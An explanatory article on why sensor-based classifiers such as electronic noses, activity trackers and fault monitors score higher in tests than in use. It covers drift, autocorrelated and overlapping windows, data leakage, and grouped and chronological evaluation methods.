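# Distribution shift in sensor data: why learned classifiers score higher in tests than in use

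## How classifiers are tested and how data shift

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign one of several labels to a new input. Many classifiers use sensor data. An electronic nose identifies a gas from the electrical resistance of a few heated metal-oxide films, a wristband distinguishes walking from climbing stairs by the wearer's movements, and a monitor bolted to a pump detects damaged bearings by their vibration. These classifiers often score close to 100% when their builders test them, but much lower on a later day, on another unit of the same device or with another person. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the probability distributions of the training data and the data the classifier receives later. Another is the test method, since some common methods give a high score to a classifier that has learned nothing useful.

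Experiments in a historic silver mine in Germany illustrate the size of the gap. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise a stretch of gallery and the direction of walking from small distortions of the Earth's magnetic field that smartphones pick up along the way. They trained each of 112 configurations three times, with nearly the same settings but different test data. They measured macro precision, the share of a classifier's predictions of each label that were correct, averaged over 95 labels. The median was 0.992 when the test data came from the same recordings as the training data, 0.797 on a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 with a new person carrying a new phone.

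### Training sets, test sets and accuracy

A classifier learns from examples, each pairing an input X with its label Y. With sensors, the input is usually a window, a short stretch cut from a longer recording. The label is what was true at that moment, such as which gas was in the chamber. The builder divides the examples into a training set, from which the program learns, and a test set, which it doesn't see until learning is over. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Testing on unseen examples shows whether the classifier has only memorised the training set. The textbook chapter *Generalization* compares two students who prepare for an exam from past papers. One memorises the answers, and the other learns the patterns behind them well enough to get 90% right. If the exam repeats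 old questions, the memoriser scores 100%, and only new questions show which student learned the patterns.

Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing. With K equally frequent labels, the chance level is 1/K, or 50% for two gases and 2.5% for 40 classes. Accuracy can mislead when classes are unequal. If 95% of the windows from a factory show a healthy machine, a program that labels every window "healthy" scores 95% but detects no faults. For this reason, Platte and colleagues chose macro precision, which gives every location the same weight and keeps the chance level at 1/K however uneven the classes are.

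Many builders use a random split, which assigns individual examples to the training and test sets by chance, for instance 80% to training and 20% to testing. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. The result is the average of the five scores.

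Both procedures assume that the examples are independent draws from one probability distribution, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). This distribution is written P(X,Y) and describes how often each input occurs together with each label. If the assumption holds, the test set is a fair sample of the data the classifier will be used on, and the measured accuracy is an average that estimates the true accuracy. With n test examples and a true accuracy p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 95% and n = 10,000 that is 0.22 percentage points, so the measured accuracy should nearly always be within about half a percentage point of the true accuracy. According to *Generalization*, nothing can be concluded about new data without this assumption or another in its place. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*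 (2018) gives time series as the example of data that are not independent, and a sensor recording is a time series.

### Why sensor data break the assumption

Measurements taken close together in time or space tend to be similar, a property called autocorrelation. According to *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), neighbouring sensor readings from industrial control systems are so strongly autocorrelated that random shuffling can put nearly identical stretches of data into both the training set and the test set. For environmental sensors, *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) found that its model's errors remained measurably correlated for up to 36 hours.

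Overlapping windows add to the problem. If each window has L measurements and starts s measurements after the previous one, neighbouring windows share (L − s)/L of their content. Platte and colleagues used windows of up to 700 measurements, or 14 seconds, and steps as short as a single measurement, which gives an overlap of up to 99.86%. Overlapping windows also provide less evidence than the same number of separate windows. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) compared two classifiers of everyday movements on windows without overlap, and then on the same recordings with 75% overlap. The number of test windows rose almost fourfold, but the information in them, measured by how far the variance of the comparison shrank, rose by a factor of only 1.75 to 1.94.

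Windows are grouped into sessions, each a continuous recording made with the same device, setup and subject. Anything peculiar to a session, from the angle of a strap to the humidity of the room, affects all its windows. Sessions are in turn grouped by person. Shi and colleagues therefore ask separately which classifier is better on these recordings, on a future recording of the same people, and for a new person. In their simulations two classifiers had the same true accuracy, so an ordinary significance test should have reported a difference in about 5% of runs. When the test treated every window as independent and the question concerned new people, it reported a difference in 72.4% of runs. Counting each person once reduced this to 5.5%.

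The distribution of sensor data can shift over time, which is called drift, because sensors age and their surroundings vary. The films in metal-oxide gas sensors work at 200 to 500 °C, and the heat slowly makes their grains grow, which changes their resistance. Sulphur compounds and silicone vapours permanently block parts of the surface, and humidity changes the baseline, the reading without any target gas, from hour to hour and season to season. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* (2026), the sensors in one array can drift at different rates and in different directions, so subtracting a constant does not correct the readings. The review also cites an early, well-known measurement in which the accuracy of a classifier for a 16-sensor array fell from 95% to less than 60% in 36 months without adjustment. Gas concentrations were unevenly spread over the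 batches of that dataset, so ageing may not explain the whole fall.

Temperature can shift sensor data within minutes. Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by small manufacturing flaws that show in its signal, such as a carrier frequency slightly off its nominal value. *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) reports that 12 Bluetooth chips of the same type warmed from about 30 to 56 °C in the first five minutes after they were switched on. Their frequency offset changed with the temperature. Moving to a different place at constant temperature reduced the classifier's accuracy a little, and changing the temperature reduced it far more. Brain recordings can also drift within a single session. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for recordings from many brain regions, reports a sharp drop in performance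 between an earlier and a later stretch of the same sessions. The paper suggests that the likely causes are movement of the probe and errors in assigning electrical spikes to individual neurons.

Data can change abruptly when the user or device is new. *MedMamba* (2026), a paper on medical recordings, notes that samples from one person share traits such as sensor placement and bodily baseline, which a classifier can exploit when that person appears in both training and test data. In the mine, the magnetic anomalies that mark a place range from −0.72 to 1.21 microtesla, while the error of a phone's magnetometer ranges from 0.1 to 0.45 microtesla. Switching phones can therefore change a reading by an amount comparable with the signal.

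### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Researchers call the data that a classifier learned from its source data, and the shifted data it has to handle its target data. Distribution shift means that P(X,Y) differs between the two. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, proposed this definition to bring order to a field in which authors used different names for the same thing and the same name for different things. The joint distribution splits into factors in two equivalent ways, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out:

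P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

P(X) is how often each reading occurs, and P(Y) is how often each label occurs. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a given reading, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of readings for a given label.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a vibration monitor trained on lightly loaded pumps may be moved to a plant with heavily loaded ones. Strong vibration is common there, but a given pattern still indicates the same bearing condition. Accuracy can still fall. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, a reading x has label 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.2)), and otherwise label 0, so the best dividing line is zero. The training readings cluster around −2 and 2 with a variance of 0.5, and the later ones around −1 and 1. The best line is still zero, but the error rate works out at about 0.5% before the shift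 and 6% after it, because more readings now fall where both labels are plausible.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a fault detector is trained on equal numbers of sound and damaged bearings and misclassifies 5% of each. In a factory where one bearing in a hundred is damaged, its accuracy is still 95%, but about five in six of its alarms are false.

In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same reading can correspond to a different label. For example, a frequency offset that identifies one of two Bluetooth chips when both are cold may identify the other once they have warmed up. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which P(X) stays the same but all the labels swap, so nobody could detect the shift from the inputs alone.

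Moreno-Torres and colleagues used "concept shift" only for cases where P(X) does not change. They excluded cases where P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, which they considered rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. This exclusion suits sensor data poorly, since an ageing part usually changes both. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) notes the criticism that covariate shift and label shift alone are not enough for common tasks, and works with a form of shift that includes both.

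### Two gases and a drifting sensor

In a hypothetical example, an experimenter wants to tell gas A from gas B with a single sensor that responds identically to both, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The sensor's baseline rises by 0.1 a day, and each reading carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gas response adds the same amount to every reading, so it can be ignored. The experimenter records gas A on days 1 to 5 and gas B on days 11 to 15.

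The readings for gas A then centre on 0.1 on the first day and 0.5 on the fifth, with an average of 0.3. The centres for gas B run from 1.1 to 1.5, with an average of 1.3. A simple classifier puts a threshold halfway between the two averages, at 0.8, and labels readings below it A and readings above it B. On days 5 and 11, when the centres are closest to the threshold, they are still three standard deviations away, so noise pushes only about one reading in 740 across. Accuracy over all ten days is 99.97%. A random split or cross-validation will give a figure very close to this, because the test readings come from the same ten days as the training readings.

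By days 21 to 25 the baseline has reached 2.1 to 2.5, at least 13 standard deviations above the threshold, so the classifier assigns B to everything. If the experimenter alternates the gases on those days, the accuracy is 50%, the chance level. It is 100% if only gas B flows and 0% if only gas A flows.

There is no label shift here, because each gas makes up half of the data in both periods. P(X) has shifted completely. P(Y|X) has changed too, since a high reading used to indicate B and no longer indicates which gas is present. Strictly speaking, P(Y|X) can't be compared between the two periods, because the training data contain no readings near 2.3. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes the general point that the usual definitions of a change in P(Y|X) break down where the source and target inputs do not overlap.

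In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) examined 18,000 public measurements of ten gases, which at least 17 publications had used to compare gas classifiers. From the recording times in the file names, they found that the gases had been recorded in separate batches, often weeks apart. They then trained a simple classifier on the first tenth of a second of each trial, about 20 seconds before any gas entered the wind tunnel. On a random split, it identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy, compared with about 10% by chance.

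### Three separate faults

Classes are confounded with time when they are recorded at different times, so that the recording time predicts the label. The two-gas recordings have this fault, which raises the test score even of a classifier that has learned nothing about gas. Testing on whole days left out of training does not reveal it, since a classifier trained without days 3 and 13 still scores close to 100% on them. If the gases had been alternated from the first day, the fault would have been revealed, because the threshold would have scored about 50% even on a random split.

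Change after training, by contrast, lowers an accuracy that was real. Suppose that gas B truly raises the reading by 1.0, and that the experimenter records only on days 1 to 5, alternating the gases. The readings centre on 0.1 to 0.5 for gas A and on 1.1 to 1.5 for gas B, and the threshold at 0.8 scores 99.97%, all as before. On days 21 to 25 gas A gives 2.1 to 2.5 and gas B gives 3.1 to 3.5, so the old threshold assigns B to everything and again scores 50%. A new threshold at 2.8 restores the 99.97%, whereas no threshold can help in the earlier version, where the gases produce identical responses. The training readings and labels have the same distribution in both versions, and the readings for gas B differ only on days 21 to 25. Before then, an outsider can distinguish the two versions only from the recording dates or some knowledge of the sensor.

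Near-copies of training readings in the test set can raise the score even without drift or a link between time and label. Suppose again that the two gases produce identical responses, and that the experimenter tosses a coin to choose the gas for each of 20 sessions. Each session has its own baseline, perhaps because the sensor sits slightly differently in its holder, and yields a thousand nearly identical readings. If the readings are split at random, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training reading nearly always copies the right label from the same session, so it scores close to 100%. In a new session it scores 50% on average. Testing on whole sessions that the classifier has not seen does reveal this fault.

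Near-copies are a form of data leakage, in which training includes information that would not be available in real use and that raises the test score. Leakage is common well beyond sensor data. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. One set of recordings can also have several faults. In the silver mine, near-copies helped raise the score to 0.992, and a new phone and a new walker lowered it to 0.532. These two scores alone are not enough to work out how much each factor contributed to the gap.

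Researchers disagree about which fault does the most harm and what to do about it. Some blame the random split and recommend a grouped or chronological split instead. A grouped split keeps all examples from one session, person, device or component together in either the training set or the test set, while a chronological split trains on earlier data and tests on later data. Others blame the recordings, because no split can repair data in which the label can be predicted from the time of recording. Critics of strict splits argue that they underestimate the accuracy many users would get. Researchers who regard drift as unavoidable work on domain adaptation, which uses target data, usually without labels, to adjust a classifier trained on source data.

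## The view that random splits overstate accuracy

Many researchers in activity recognition and digital health think plenty of classifiers never had their published accuracy, because they were tested on random splits. A random split puts windows from the same recording in both the training set and the test set, so the score measures how well the classifier labels moments next to those it was trained on. Users need to know how well it will work next week, on another person or on another unit of the same device. Even with a perfectly stable sensor, the test would be easier than the task in use. Anyone who still has the recordings can check this claim by splitting them differently and training again.

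### How much of a test window is already in the training set

With window length L and step s, neighbouring windows share (L − s)/L of their measurements, so two-second windows with a one-second step, an ordinary choice, share 50%. A test window can share more than that with the training set, because it has neighbours on both sides. The window from second 1 to second 3 shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after it. If a random 80% of the windows go into the training set, both neighbours of a test window land there in 64% of cases, and the classifier has then trained on every measurement in the test window. In 32% of cases it has trained on half of them, and in 4% it has trained on none. On average, 80% of the measurements in a test window are also in the training set.

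Shorter steps make this worse. Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, describe a study in which Li and colleagues recognised five activities from sensors in a carpet. Li and colleagues used three-second windows with a step of 0.02 seconds and split the windows at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Neighbouring windows therefore share 99.3% of their measurements, and 96% of the test windows have an immediate neighbour in the training set. With so many near-copies, a classifier can score close to 100% without learning how the activities differ.

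Setting s equal to L removes the shared measurements. Jordao, Nazare and colleagues proposed this as one way to prevent the bias in *Human Activity Recognition Based on Wearable Sensor Data* (2018). It only partly prevents the bias, because successive windows from a ten-minute walk still come from the same person, with the same strap position and pace.

### Recognising the recording and recalling its label

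When every window from a recording has the same label, a classifier can use those shared traits to identify the recording and assign its label. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives a small hypothetical example. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten measurements of walking speed. With a random split, a measurement of 0.4 in the test set matches several in the training set, all from the slow healthy walker, so the classifier correctly labels it "healthy", and it scores 100% overall. On people who were not in the training data, it misclassifies the slow healthy walker and the fast patient, and its accuracy is roughly 50%.

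Real recordings contain enough personal detail for a classifier to score well on a random split by identifying people. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) used recordings of electrical brain activity, made with 19 electrodes on the scalp, from 33 people with major depression and 30 without. They cut the recordings into two-second windows with no overlap and trained a classifier, without giving it diagnoses, to tell which of the 63 people a window came from. They then looked up the diagnosis of whichever person it picked. This separated patients from healthy people perfectly, so a perfect score on a random split of these recordings is no evidence that a classifier has found a sign of depression. There may well be one, since a classifier they tested only on new people still did far better than guessing.

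Holding out whole sessions would not have prevented this. In another dataset, of 15 people in four sessions over 199 days, the same researchers found that differences between people made up 70.2% of the variance in the signal's strength at various frequencies, while differences between sessions made up 2.4%. A classifier trained on day 1 to recognise the 15 people still picked the right person 75% of the time on day 200, against a chance level of 6.7%.

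Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, used this mechanism to build a test for any dataset with one label per person. The tester shuffles the diagnoses among the participants, which removes any link between the sensor data and the disease but still gives all of one person's recordings the same label. The tester then makes a random split, trains the classifier, and repeats the process many times, reshuffling each time. If the classifier still beats chance on average, it has been recognising individual people.

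They applied the test to voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, who had each made at least 100 on their phones. They measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient's recording above a random healthy person's, which is 0.5 for guessing. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUC centred on 0.95. The AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled results, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease. For recordings of people tapping on the screen, the true diagnoses gave a clearly higher AUC than most shuffles. The shuffled scores fell as the number of participants rose, up to 240 for voice, since it is harder to tell many people apart than a few. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (2021) reports the same check on recordings of the movements of autistic and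 non-autistic children, and also reports that a classifier could identify every participant without error.

### Early critiques in activity recognition

In activity recognition, knowing the bout of activity reveals the label, but knowing the person doesn't, because each person supplies several labels. Someone who walks for five minutes without a break produces a long run of similar windows, all labelled "walking".

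Hammerla and Plötz (2015) made this argument early, in *Let's (not) stick together*. Researchers had usually treated a classifier's accuracy on people it had trained on as an upper bound on its performance. Hammerla and Plötz showed that random cross-validation scores cannot serve as that bound, because adjacent windows are not statistically independent. They proposed "meta-segmented" cross-validation, which keeps neighbouring windows together. On two datasets, this method gave significantly lower scores across a variety of classifiers. Scores fell most for prolonged, repetitive activities, as one would expect if near-identical windows in the training and test sets had been raising them.

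Saeb and colleagues tested this by training a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on smartphone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, lying down, walking and climbing stairs. With random cross-validation, the error was 2% with two people in the dataset and stayed there as they added more. When they tested on people left out of training, the error fell from 27% with two people in the dataset to about 7% with 30. Training on more people should make a classifier more accurate on new people, and this improvement appeared only with the second method.

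In *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019) tested four simple classifiers on recordings of 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises. They compared random with subject-wise cross-validation, with and without overlapping windows. Random cross-validation raised the scores of nearest neighbours and decision trees by about 10% on average even when the windows did not overlap, which is the evidence against Jordao and colleagues' simple cure. With overlapping windows, it raised them by 16%. Nearest neighbours copies the label of the most similar training windows, and decision trees can come close to storing individual examples. The scores of naive Bayes and nearest centroid hardly changed, presumably because these classifiers reduce each class to a few averages and similar statistics and so cannot memorise single windows.

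Dehghani and colleagues moved the window forward 0.2 seconds at a time, whatever its length, so consecutive 0.25-second windows shared 20% of their data and consecutive 7-second windows shared 97%. Under random cross-validation, the scores of nearest neighbours and decision trees rose with window length. Under subject-wise cross-validation, that trend disappeared and overlap did not improve scores. A builder who relied on the random split would have chosen long, heavily overlapping windows for no real benefit.

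Researchers were slow to change their methods after these critiques. Of the 13 earlier studies that Jordao and colleagues tabulated, nine used windows with 50% overlap and the other four did not describe how they made their windows. Only four of the 13 tested on people left out of training. When Jordao and colleagues re-ran several leading methods with no content shared between training and test data, accuracy fell by ten percentage points on average. Five years later, Tello and colleagues listed 18 studies, published from 2017 to 2023, that combined sliding windows with a random split.

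Differences in how people move must account for part of the drop in accuracy on new people. Micucci and colleagues, who published a dataset of falls and daily activities, attributed the drop entirely to these differences, according to Tello and colleagues. Such differences cannot explain a result that Tello and colleagues obtained from a single home fitted with motion and door sensors. They trained a random forest on windows of 30 sensor events, each starting one event after the last, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that the classifier gets right, averaged over the classes. Balanced accuracy was 92.9% with a random split and 60.1% when they kept all windows from the same day together.

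The errors also fit this explanation. Taking medicine in the morning and taking it in the evening happen in the same room and trigger the same sensors. The classifier got more than 72% of these windows right with the random split, but fewer than 23% with whole days held out. Days in a home do differ, so some of the 33-point drop may reflect real change rather than near-copies. When Tello and colleagues held out people on two sets of body-worn recordings, the drops were 5.4 and 12.2 points, but each test set contained only two people.

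### Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of leakage

The problem extends beyond activity recognition. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews in which researchers documented errors in their own fields, and every review included cases of data leakage. They distinguish eight types of leakage, which the table pairs with hypothetical sensor examples.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The builder reports the accuracy on the training windows |
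| Preprocessing on training and test data together | The builder scales every window by the mean of the whole dataset, then splits |
| Feature selection on training and test data together | The builder picks the frequencies that best separate the classes in all the data, then splits |
| Duplicates | The same recording is in the dataset under two file names |
| Illegitimate features | A fault detector receives the repair log as an input |
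| Temporal leakage | The builder trains on March and tests on January, to predict future faults |
| Non-independence of training and test data | Windows from one person are on both sides of the split |
| Sampling bias in the test data | The builder tests in one factory and claims the accuracy for all factories |

Splitting windows at random is a case of non-independence between training and test examples. Kapoor and Narayanan call the extreme case, in which both come from the same people or units, "unfortunately common".

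Published totals differ because the survey kept changing. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 329 affected papers. The journal version, published a year later, drew on 22 reviews and listed 294. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's website of the same title covered 41 reviews and 648 affected papers in 30 fields. Eleven of the 41 reviews report non-independence, in fields from satellite imaging to computer networks.

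None of these totals is a rate. Kapoor and Narayanan call theirs a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. But people tend to write such reviews where they already suspect problems, and 156 of the 648 papers come from a single review of legal research. There is similar, more recent evidence from sensor data. An audit in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* covered 18 studies, published between 2019 and 2026, of data for detecting attacks on industrial plants. It found that fewer than half carefully separated training and test data.

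### Grouped splits and preprocessing

The remedy is a grouped split, but the builder must first decide what counts as a group. In leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, each person is a group and each round holds out one person. With 17 people, the classifier trains 17 times, each time on 16 people. Grouped k-fold cross-validation holds out several groups at a time. With 30 people and five folds, each round trains on 24 people and tests on the other six.

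Saeb and colleagues used a simulation to check that subject-wise splitting, which keeps each person's data entirely in either the training or the test set, brings the estimated error closer to the true error. They generated data for 4 to 32 simulated people, half of them ill, and trained random forests on the data. They then measured the true error on ten more simulated people left out of the cross-validation. The subject-wise estimate followed the true error closely, while the random-split estimate was far too low, especially with few people. These results depend on the simulation's assumption about how the effects of disease and personal traits add up, which may not hold for real data.

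Leaving out one person at a time has its own weaknesses. People differ a lot, so scores vary widely from one test subject to the next. For this reason, Gaël Varoquaux, in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, advises against this method and recommends repeated splits that each hold out 10% to 20% of the data. With very small datasets, even the average score can mislead. For the four walkers above, a classifier that copies the label of the person with the closest walking speed gets all four wrong, while a coin toss would get two right on average.

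Measurements are often grouped at several levels. In *Colon Tumor Discrimination* (2024), an optical probe took several measurements of each tissue sample, and some patients supplied several samples. Keeping all measurements of a sample on the same side of the split is not enough there, because a patient may have given only healthy tissue, and a classifier that recognises the patient can then infer the label. The researchers describe splitting by patient, the highest level, as good practice. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends choosing the level at which the experimental conditions are drawn afresh. By this rule, a million measurements from one run on one device count as one observation, however many windows they yield.

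A grouped split fails if information from the test set reaches the training set before training starts. Builders usually rescale each sensor channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They have to compute both numbers on the training data alone and apply them unchanged to the test data. The same rule covers selecting features, filling in missing values, and oversampling, which adds copies or blends of examples from rare classes. A blend made before the split can end up in the training set while the two examples it came from are in the test set. Tello and colleagues point to Ni and colleagues (2020), who oversampled and rescaled their activity data before splitting them at random.

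Settings such as window length or the number of trees also need to be tuned on people who are in neither the training group nor the test group. For one of their datasets, Tello and colleagues trained the classifier on five people, tuned it on two others and tested it on the remaining two. If they had tuned it on the test subjects, the settings would have suited those two people better than they suited anyone new.

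### Which group to hold out

Proponents of this view disagree mainly over what belongs in a group. Saeb and colleagues argue that this depends on the classifier's intended use. A classifier that will diagnose new patients needs a test on new people, and one that will move between hospitals needs a test on a hospital left out of training. A personal classifier, which follows one patient over time, can be trained on that patient's earlier data. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same allowance and do not count dependence between training and test data as leakage if the data the claim is about depend on the training data in the same way, so the same split can be valid for one claim and not for another.

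Max Little, who reviewed Saeb and colleagues' paper before publication, argued that subject-wise splits are not a safe default. If each person's measurements form a cluster but are independent within it, all the data are independent draws from one mixture of clusters. A random split then satisfies the standard assumption that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution. A subject-wise split violates it because the training and test data come from different clusters. Little supported this with data from a study of speech in Parkinson's disease, in which one person's successive measurements had an average correlation of only 0.06.

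Little's argument is sound for a classifier that will be used only on the people in its training data. A new patient, though, forms a cluster that the training data do not contain. Independence within clusters doesn't help, because the classifier can use the cluster itself to identify the person. Saeb and colleagues replied that a random split of a small dataset would let them diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Little also suspected that subject-wise splits leave classifiers with too little to learn from and so understate accuracy, an argument that other critics have developed. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found some sign of this effect in their phone data, but concluded that it could not by itself explain the gap between the two kinds of split.

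Little's warning about false confidence is harder to dismiss. If all the healthy participants in a study are younger than the patients, a classifier can learn to detect age instead of illness. It will also score well on held-out people, since their ages differ in the same way, and readers may trust the result because the researchers split the data by person, as recommended.

Suppose a wristband asks each buyer to record ten minutes of every activity and then trains on those recordings. Testing it on people who never calibrated it would not measure how well it works for buyers, so the owner's data belongs in both the training and test sets. Splitting the owner's windows at random is still wrong, because it puts near-copies from one session in both sets. It also lets the classifier learn from moments that come after the ones it is tested on, which Saeb and colleagues object to even for personal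 classifiers. Each session has to go entirely into one set, and the test sessions have to come later than the training sessions.

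## How to test a classifier on later data

A grouped split ignores dates, so the builder may train a gas classifier on sessions from March and September and test it on one from June. The training data then cover the sensor's condition both before and after the test session. A classifier in use can learn only from past data, so to measure the effect of drift, the builder has to train on earlier data and test on later data. There are several ways to do this, and they measure different things.

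### A single chronological hold-out

The simplest procedure has one cutoff date:

1. Sort the sessions by recording time.
2. Choose a cutoff. Sessions that ended before it go into the training set, and sessions that began after it go into the test set. Discard any session that runs across it.
3. Tune settings such as window length on the last part of the training period, never on the test period.
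4. Compute the scaling factors and select the features on the training sessions alone, then train the classifier and leave it unchanged.
5. Score it separately for each week or month of the test period, choosing slots long enough to hold a useful number of examples.

The scores show how well the classifier would have worked if the builder had installed it on the cutoff date and never updated it. Unlike a single overall score, they also show whether accuracy fell immediately, slowly or not at all.

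Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, ran such a test on data from circuit board production. An optical machine inspects the soldering and flags many good boards as defective, and workers have to recheck every flagged board. A classifier placed between the machine and the workers could remove false alarms. Pfab and Rothering's targets, set in advance, were to remove at least 40% of the false alarms and let through at most 1% of the real defects. They built their classifiers on the first half of the data, using a random split within it, and cut the second half into five successive slices.

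Two classifiers met both targets on the random test set, on average over ten trainings. In the first later slice they let through 7.3% and 10.2% of the real defects, and neither got below 5% in any of the five slices. Both still removed more than 40% of the false alarms in nearly every slice, so monitoring the workload alone would not have revealed the problem. Slow drift alone is unlikely to explain the loss, because it was already present in the first slice. Pfab and Rothering found that their data form clusters, some of which appear only in certain periods, and a random split puts parts of the same cluster into both the training and test sets. Results also varied widely across the ten trainings, so some of the trained classifiers probably missed the defect limit even on the random test set.

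### Rolling-origin evaluation

A single cutoff can flatter a classifier by chance. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, who study programs that detect malicious Android apps, call this "temporal luck". With sensors, a cutoff just after a technician has replaced a worn part would have the same effect. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the hold-out with several cutoffs, which are the "origins". With twelve months of data it could go as follows:

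1. Train on months 1 to 6 and test on month 7.
2. Move the cutoff forward by a month, train again from scratch and test on month 8.
3. Continue up to month 12, which gives six scores.
4. Report all six, including the worst.

The training window can grow or slide. A growing window keeps all the past data, so the second round trains on months 1 to 7 and the last on months 1 to 11. A sliding window drops the oldest month each time, so the second round trains on months 2 to 7 and the last on months 6 to 11. The growing window has more examples, which helps as long as the old ones still resemble the new, but old examples can make the classifier worse when the sensor drifts.

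The hypothetical gas sensor shows how much the choice of window can matter. As before, gas B raises the reading by 1.0 and the baseline rises by 0.1 a day, but now both gases are recorded every day for 30 days. A growing window averages 1.55 for gas A and 2.55 for gas B, so the threshold is 2.05. On day 31 gas A reads about 3.1 and gas B about 4.1. Both are above the threshold, so accuracy is 50%. A sliding window of five days puts the threshold at 3.3. Gas A is then two standard deviations below it and gas B eight above, so accuracy is about 98.9%.

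Rolling-origin evaluation tests regular retraining, so it suits a builder who plans to retrain every month and wants to estimate how well each new classifier will perform the following month. The six scores are not independent, because neighbouring rounds share most of their training data. Scoring each classifier on all the later months, instead of only the first, also shows how fast its performance declines.

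### A gap between training and test periods

Data recorded just after a cutoff resemble data recorded just before it, and some windows contain measurements from both sides. With windows of 700 measurements and a step of one, as in the mine, 699 windows straddle any cutoff inside a recording. Discarding them keeps the training and test data from sharing measurements, but the data on either side of the cutoff are still autocorrelated.

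The builder can therefore discard all data from a period between the training and test sets. This gap should be at least as long as a window, the time the autocorrelation lasts, and the delay before labels arrive. For instance, the state of a pump bearing may be certain only once a mechanic has opened the pump. If that takes three weeks, a classifier built on 1 June can learn only from recordings made up to about 11 May. A test without a three-week gap would let it learn from labels that were not yet available.

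A test with a gap between the training and test data measures how well the classifier works when its newest training data are that old. The builder can also find out how often to retrain by testing gaps of zero, one, two and four weeks, keeping the test month and the length of the training window the same. If the score hardly changes, monthly retraining is enough.

### Prequential evaluation

Some classifiers learn continuously from a stream of examples. For these, Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, describe prequential evaluation, also known as test-then-train:

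1. The classifier predicts the label of a new example.
2. The true label arrives, and the tester notes the error e, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.
3. The classifier trains on the example.
4. The next example arrives, and the cycle starts again.

Every example is a test before it becomes training material. A plain average of all the errors gives a pessimistic estimate, as Haug et al. note, because it includes the early mistakes of a barely trained classifier. It also reacts slowly to drift, since a long good record outweighs a bad week. A fading factor α, a number between 0 and 1, solves both problems by giving old errors less weight. After example i, the faded error rate P(i) is

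P(i) = S(i) / N(i), with S(i) = e(i) + α · S(i−1) and N(i) = 1 + α · N(i−1)

and both S and N start at zero. N approaches 1/(1 − α), which is roughly the number of recent examples that matter: 100 for α = 0.99 and 1,000 for α = 0.999. The computer has to store only two numbers. A sliding window over the latest errors is the alternative, but it has to store them all, and the score jumps when a run of old errors drops out of the window.

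Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use a stream of eight examples in which a classifier gets the third and the seventh wrong. With their α of 0.5, which is far too low for real use but easy to follow by hand, the formula gives these error rates:

| After example | Plain average | Faded error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7% | 6.3% |
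| 7 | 28.6% | 53.5% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 26.7% |

The faded rate shows how well a classifier that keeps learning is currently performing, but it can mislead on sensor data because consecutive windows often have the same label. If a wearer walks for five minutes and the device cuts one window per second, 300 windows in a row are labeled "walking". A program that repeats the previous label makes one mistake per bout and scores 99.7% without using the sensor data. Having the classifier label a whole session before it receives any of that session's labels avoids this problem.

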